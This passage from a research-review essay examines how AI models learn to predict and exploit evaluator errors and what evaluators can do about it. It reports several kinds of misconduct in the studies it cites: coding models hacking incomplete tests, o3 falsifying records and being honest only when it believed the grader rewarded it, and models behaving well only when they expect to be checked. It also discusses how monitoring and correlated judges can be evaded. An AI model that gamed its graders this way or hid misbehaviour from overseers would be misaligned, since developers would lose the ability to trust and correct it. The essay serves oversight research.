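*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) comes closest to measuring understanding and exploitation in the same models. The researchers trained coding models on an incomplete set of tests that a program could pass without solving the problem. They counted a program as a hack if it passed these tests but failed a complete set. At regular points during training, they also showed the model the same set of programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and how it might pass without solving the task. Two AI judges scored the answers.

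In the main 14-billion-parameter model, scores for judging correctness passed the researchers' threshold around step 27 of training, scores for predicting acceptance around step 47, and scores for explaining how a program could exploit the tests around step 103. Frequent hacking began only around step 164. A combined score also predicted later hacking. Checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high score were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 25% for checkpoints that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had a low score.

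The model sometimes used a shortcut before it understood that it was one. In one example, it used a shortcut at step 40 and believed the solution was valid. It had doubts by step 80, and at step 140 it acknowledged that the program didn't solve the problem but would pass. The model may have first succeeded through trial and error and understood why only later.

The researchers also compared models of different sizes at the end of training.

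| Model size | Combined score | Rate of hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Understanding and exploitation rise together, but the two models compared differ in more than size. The figures for the 7-billion-parameter model match those the paper gives for a model without instruction tuning, while the 14-billion-parameter model was instruction-tuned. With instruction tuning, the smaller model scored 0.74, so size may explain little of the difference between their scores. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama had the highest score, 0.82, but hacked only 48% of the time.

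The score is also an incomplete measure of approval prediction because it covers only programs that passed the tests without solving the task. A model that suspects every program of exploiting the tests could score well, so the score gives no information about f and is closer to r than to a full measure of forecasting. The AI judges graded how specific the model's answers were but didn't check them against the tests' verdicts. Because the tests had the same flaws for every model size, the experiment can't show whether understanding grows faster than evaluator error.

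No study yet seems to have measured both forecasting skill and false approvals across successive generations of models on the same tasks. Such a study could use five successive models from one developer and about 1,000 unpublished tasks with known answers. Some tasks should be easy for the oldest model and others too hard for the newest. Each model would write several answers to every task, and three evaluators would judge them: a pool of people, one fixed AI judge, and an AI judge from the same generation as the model.

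The researchers would calculate e separately for each model's own answers. Each model would then see the same number of past verdicts and forecast the rest, both for its own answers and for a common set. The common set would show whether forecasting had improved in general. A model might do worse on its own answers, because it can't exploit a mistake it hasn't noticed.

The researchers could replace the invented numbers in the four cases with measured ones by combining the oldest and newest models' forecasting skill with the evaluators' error rates on those models' answers. The fixed AI judge's error rates would show how much harder the newer models' work had become to judge, and the changing judge's would show whether better judges made up for it. The researchers would also need to train copies of each model on the evaluators' scores, because G is only the gain a model could make, which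 it may not pursue.

The main practical difficulty is that good evaluators make few mistakes to study. If an evaluator misjudges 5% of 1,000 tasks, the estimate of r is based on only those 50 errors and has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a rise from 0.3 to 0.6, but detecting a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 would require several times as many tasks.

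## What can evaluators do about being predicted?

Evaluators can try to make fewer mistakes, make their mistakes harder to predict, or give the model less reason to act on its predictions. A model's net gain from exploitation is G = e × r − (1 − e) × f. Making fewer mistakes lowers e. Making mistakes harder to predict lowers r, because the model identifies fewer of them, or raises f, because it mistakes more correct verdicts for errors. Training a model to be honest whatever the grader rewards doesn't change G, but the model would no longer pursue that gain.

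### Giving raters evidence

The most direct way to reduce human raters' mistakes is to give them an AI assistant. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with access to a search engine judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

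Different groups of raters then saw different parts of the fact-checker's output for the 280 doubtful sentences. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, individual raters who saw only its search results and quoted evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When its verdict was wrong, the evidence made no significant difference. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Having raters with evidence handle the doubtful sentences reduced mistakes of both kinds combined from 12.3% for the fact-checker alone to 8.7%.

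The benefit of assistance disappeared as the raters gained practice. In a later round, the accuracy of unaided raters from the same pool had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Evidence no longer helped raters on the doubtful sentences, and seeing the fact-checker's full output, including its confidence, made them less accurate.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) also supports assistance that leaves the conclusion to the person. Participants had to choose the legal provision that applied to illegal online content. "Evaluative" assistance set out evidence for and against the options. When the AI was wrong, participants had about 11 times the odds of choosing correctly with evaluative assistance as with a conventional explanation, which would raise a success rate of 20% to about 73%.

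### When help spreads the assistant's mistakes

Other kinds of assistance can make raters less accurate on the questions that the assisting model gets wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as recognising deception and unsafe plans. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short justification. Others worked with Gemini, which split the task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table shows the accuracy of the most common answer among three raters. The second row covers only questions that the assisting model got wrong when it answered alone. These questions differ between Claude and Gemini, so the row has a baseline for each.

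| Share judged correctly | No help | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Task in parts (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions the model got wrong | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Raters' overall accuracy was about the same with and without assistance, but they missed 18.8% or 15.1% of the unsafe plans with it and 10.3% without it. They rarely picked the right candidate when Sonnet had ranked a wrong one first, even though they couldn't see the ranking. On one set of questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so raters were mostly reviewing its work. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison between conditions is observational, so it doesn't establish that the assistance caused the differences.

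Earlier work found a milder version of the same pattern. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested the effect of showing people a model's two best answers to 122 questions on which it was unsure. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but did not significantly raise it where the model was wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also concludes that it is hard to help judges who know that an AI system is usually right.

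Results from a legal setting were better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that assisted reviewers of court documents caught most of the AI's mistakes, and that following its good advice helped them more than following its bad advice hurt them. The results may differ partly because the assistant was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every legal requirement they checked, whereas people and models did about equally well in the study by Shi and colleagues.

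If raters adopt an assistant's mistakes, a model that knows the assistant's weaknesses can predict the raters better. In an invented example, assistance reduces the raters' error rate e from 0.10 to 0.07, but r rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and f falls from 0.05 to 0.02. As a result, G rises from −0.015 to +0.030. The raters make 30% fewer mistakes, but the model now benefits from exploiting those that remain. This is most likely when the assistant is an older or weaker model that the model under evaluation understands well.

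Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* argues that several obvious safety measures would not stop a model from playing the training game, and she expects the model to exploit the subtler mistakes that better raters would still make. The legal provisions experiment somewhat supports her view. Participants' odds of choosing correctly were about ten times as high when the AI's suggestion was far from correct as when it was nearly correct.

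### Scoring by later outcomes

A developer can also wait and score work by its results, for example by whether a program runs for six months without failing. Hiding a flaw from a hurried reviewer then doesn't raise the score if the flaw causes visible trouble before scoring. OpenAI announced a mild version of this after the GPT-4o episode, saying it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

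Judging a model by outcomes gives it far fewer scores to learn from, and luck affects many of them. Some harms, such as a supply chain's weakness in a rare crisis, also take too long to appear. Someone also has to measure the outcomes, and Cotra expects that a model with enough influence on the world could earn reward by "arranging events or changing records" as well as by doing good work.

### How people adapt to a rule

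Research on strategic classification studies how to judge people who adapt to the rule that scores them. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, give the example of a school that admits pupils by the number of books in their home, because that number correlates with success at school. Once parents know this, they can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

The researchers describe the situation as a game in which a player called Jury publishes a rule f, which returns +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A player called Contestant has features x and can change them to y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant chooses the y that maximises

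f(y) − c(x, y).

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a Contestant that would be rejected will change its features if that gets it accepted at a cost below 2. Jury can anticipate this and set a stricter rule. Suppose the pupils who will do well are those with more than 50 books at home, and each extra book costs 0.1. A family will then buy up to 19 books to get its child accepted. If the school requires 70 books, every family with more than 50 will meet the requirement and no other family will, so the school makes no mistakes.

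Qualified families with 51 to 69 books have to buy books they don't need. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls such costs the social burden. A rater who compensates for padding by demanding longer answers would similarly force an honest model to pad. Unlike buying extra books, what a model does to meet a published criterion can improve its work, so publishing the criterion can also help.

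### When a secret rule backfires

Hardt and colleagues doubt that evaluators can reliably keep a rule secret, because it can leak and outsiders can often infer it from its verdicts. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that secrecy can also hurt the evaluator. The table continues the school example. The requirement is 70 books, but in the secret version families believe it is 60.

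| Books at home | Will do well | Public requirement | Secret requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | no | buys none, rejected | buys 15, rejected |
| 55 | yes | buys 15, accepted | buys 5, wrongly rejected |
| 62 | yes | buys 8, accepted | buys none, wrongly rejected |
| 75 | yes | buys none, accepted | buys none, accepted |

The school made its rule stricter because it assumed families would respond to it, but families can't respond correctly to a secret rule. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the error rate under the secret rule minus the error rate under the same rule when it is public. They prove that secrecy can change a verdict only from acceptance to rejection. Some of those rejections may be correct, so the price of opacity can be negative. It must be positive if secrecy changes the verdict for more than twice as many people as the public rule classifies wrongly.

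They also used 20,222 real loan requests to simulate applicants who adapt to a lender's rule. Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few of the lender's past decisions. The increase was still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions.

These results apply to evaluators who tighten their criteria to account for gaming and then hide them. A model that isn't given the criteria may have good work rejected because it predicted them incorrectly. The criteria are also hard to keep secret during training, since a model can receive over a million verdicts from one judge. Secret criteria are more useful for a final test that the developer runs once and never trains on.

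### Rotating evaluators and mixed panels

An evaluator can also publish several rules and draw one at random for each case. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, prove that the best random mixture is never worse than the best single rule, since a mixture can always use the same rule. The best mixture is strictly better if the best single rule still makes mistakes and there are two equally good rules such that the best way to game one is never the best way to game the other.

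Suppose one rater checks only an answer's sources and another only its arithmetic, and the model can disguise faults in one of these but not both. It can always get a faulty answer past a rater it knows in advance, but only half the time if the rater is chosen at random. In Hardt's game, random choice lowers the gain from disguising the fault from 2 to 1, so the model would put at most half as much effort into it. Choosing raters at random doesn't help if the same disguise fools both, which is a real risk with AI judges because they share many mistakes. It also doesn't help if the model can tell from the task which rater will score the answer.

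Drawing a rater at random is very different from giving random verdicts, which slow the learning of good work as much as the learning of exploits. Suppose an evaluator replaces half its verdicts with coin tosses. A good answer that used to earn approval 80% of the time now earns it 65% of the time, and a bad one goes from 40% to 45%. The difference between them falls from 40 points to 20, so training needs at least four times as many verdicts to detect it as reliably. The model's net gain from exploitation also halves, but a positive gain stays positive.

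A mixed panel of people and AI judges can reduce the overlap in mistakes. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between errors was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini, but only about 0.41 for either model and a group of unaided people. If two evaluators each pass a share p of bad answers and their errors have a correlation of φ, both pass a bad answer with probability

p² + φ × p × (1 − p).

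If two evaluators each pass 20% of bad answers, a panel that requires both to approve would pass 13.6% of them when the correlation between the evaluators is 0.60 and 10.6% when it is 0.41. This assumes that the correlation is the same for bad answers as for the tasks in the study. The panel would also reject more good answers than either evaluator alone, about 15% at a correlation of 0.41 if each evaluator rejects 10%.

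A panel could avoid this drawback if it knew which member to believe when members disagree. Shi and colleagues found that always choosing correctly between people and Sonnet would have raised accuracy from 65.3% for Sonnet alone to 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and evaluators, even the best selection rule for each was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better evaluator alone. Human members are also less useful if they see the AI's answer before judging, because their mistakes then become more like the AI's.

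### Checks that the model knows about

Some evaluations work only if the people or models being evaluated know about them. Ticket inspections on a train reduce fare-dodging because passengers expect them, while secret inspections would only measure how many people dodge fares. In the earlier example of the tidy but faulty program and the correct but cluttered one, a model submits the correct program if it thinks the chance of hidden tests is above about 19%. A developer could therefore run those tests on a quarter of all tasks and get correct programs on every task, provided the model knows the rate and can't tell which tasks those are. If the developer keeps the tests secret and doesn't train on the results, the tests reveal the fault but don't change what the model submits.

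The announcement has to be credible, so the developer must run the tests and act on the results. And a model that behaves well because it expects a check may behave differently when it doesn't expect one. In the version of the metagaming post that OpenAI published, Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that a model working with sensitive data, for example, might conclude that nobody is likely to log its actions. A developer who wants to know how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching needs tests that the model doesn't recognise, and those tests can't also deter it from misbehaving.

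### Honesty whatever the grader rewards

A developer could instead train the model to be honest regardless of what it believes the grader rewards. The promise-breaking test by Højmark and colleagues could show whether this worked. Late in its capabilities training, o3 mostly kept its promise only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. After successful honesty training, a model should keep its promise either way.

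Alignment training greatly reduced o3's tendency to falsify records, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya explain how a model could pass such training without becoming more honest. It could reason about what the training rewards instead of about users' interests or OpenAI's written principles for its models. If it guessed wrong and lost reward, it might learn to guess better more easily than it would learn a different motive. Evaluators can also be wrong about which behaviour is honest.

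Penalising a model for reasoning about its evaluators could make that reasoning harder to see. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against a model's chain of thought, or against probes of its internal activity, may teach it to avoid detection. Cotra similarly expects that punishing a model for a failed attempt to seize control would make it more patient and calculating.

Ordinary safety work can have the same effect. When developers catch misbehaviour in real use, they often turn it into a new test and improve the model until it passes. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that this may repeatedly favour models that misbehave only when nobody would catch them.

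### Predicting the evaluator to correct the feedback

Developers can also use predictions about evaluators to correct the feedback evaluators give. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but the evaluators approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. If the developers knew what the evaluators believed, they could treat the approval as praise for grasping the ball and not for blocking the view.

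Lang and Forré assume that people judge behaviour by a set of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball and how jerkily it moved. The evaluator's score for a video is the sum, over all features, of how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present times how much they value it. The true value uses the same weights but replaces the evaluator's beliefs with what actually happened. In this invented example, the developer knows the beliefs and the scores:

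| Video | Believed grasp | Believed jerkiness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

Video A shows that a grasp is worth 10. In video B, half a grasp accounts for 5 points, so jerkiness must be worth −2. If the hand in video A moved smoothly but never touched the ball, the video's true value is 0, but standard training would have given it a reward of 10.

This works only if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough between cases. If the evaluator believed that every grasp was equally jerky and that the hand never moved jerkily without grasping the ball, many combinations of weights would fit the scores. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs cover every combination of features possible in the environment.

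Lang and Forré's approach is more realistic than the earlier one by Lang and colleagues, which required a probability for every possible course of events. The developer also doesn't need to know the evaluator's concepts, as long as a linear transformation can convert the features in the developer's model into them. Lang and Forré suggest taking those features from the internal representations of a large AI model. They present this as a preliminary proposal, and the paper is purely theoretical.

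Two problems described earlier also apply here. The AI model would have to predict what a less informed person believes, and the experiments with exam questions suggest that current models do this poorly. The developer would also have to know that the hand missed the ball. As with the diamond in the vault, nobody has a reliable way to get that information from a system that understands more than its evaluators do.

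Less accurate predictions could still help an evaluator decide what to check again. Suppose an evaluator misjudges 10 of 100 tasks, and a forecaster spots 3 of these mistakes and wrongly flags 4.5 correct verdicts on average. A model that used these predictions to exploit the evaluator would lose more approvals than it gained. But if the evaluator used them to choose what to recheck, a false alarm would only add one extra check. The evaluator would find 3 mistakes among the 7.5 flagged tasks, compared with 0.75 among the same number chosen at random. The developer would need to trust the forecaster, since a model could deliberately leave a mistake unflagged to let it pass.
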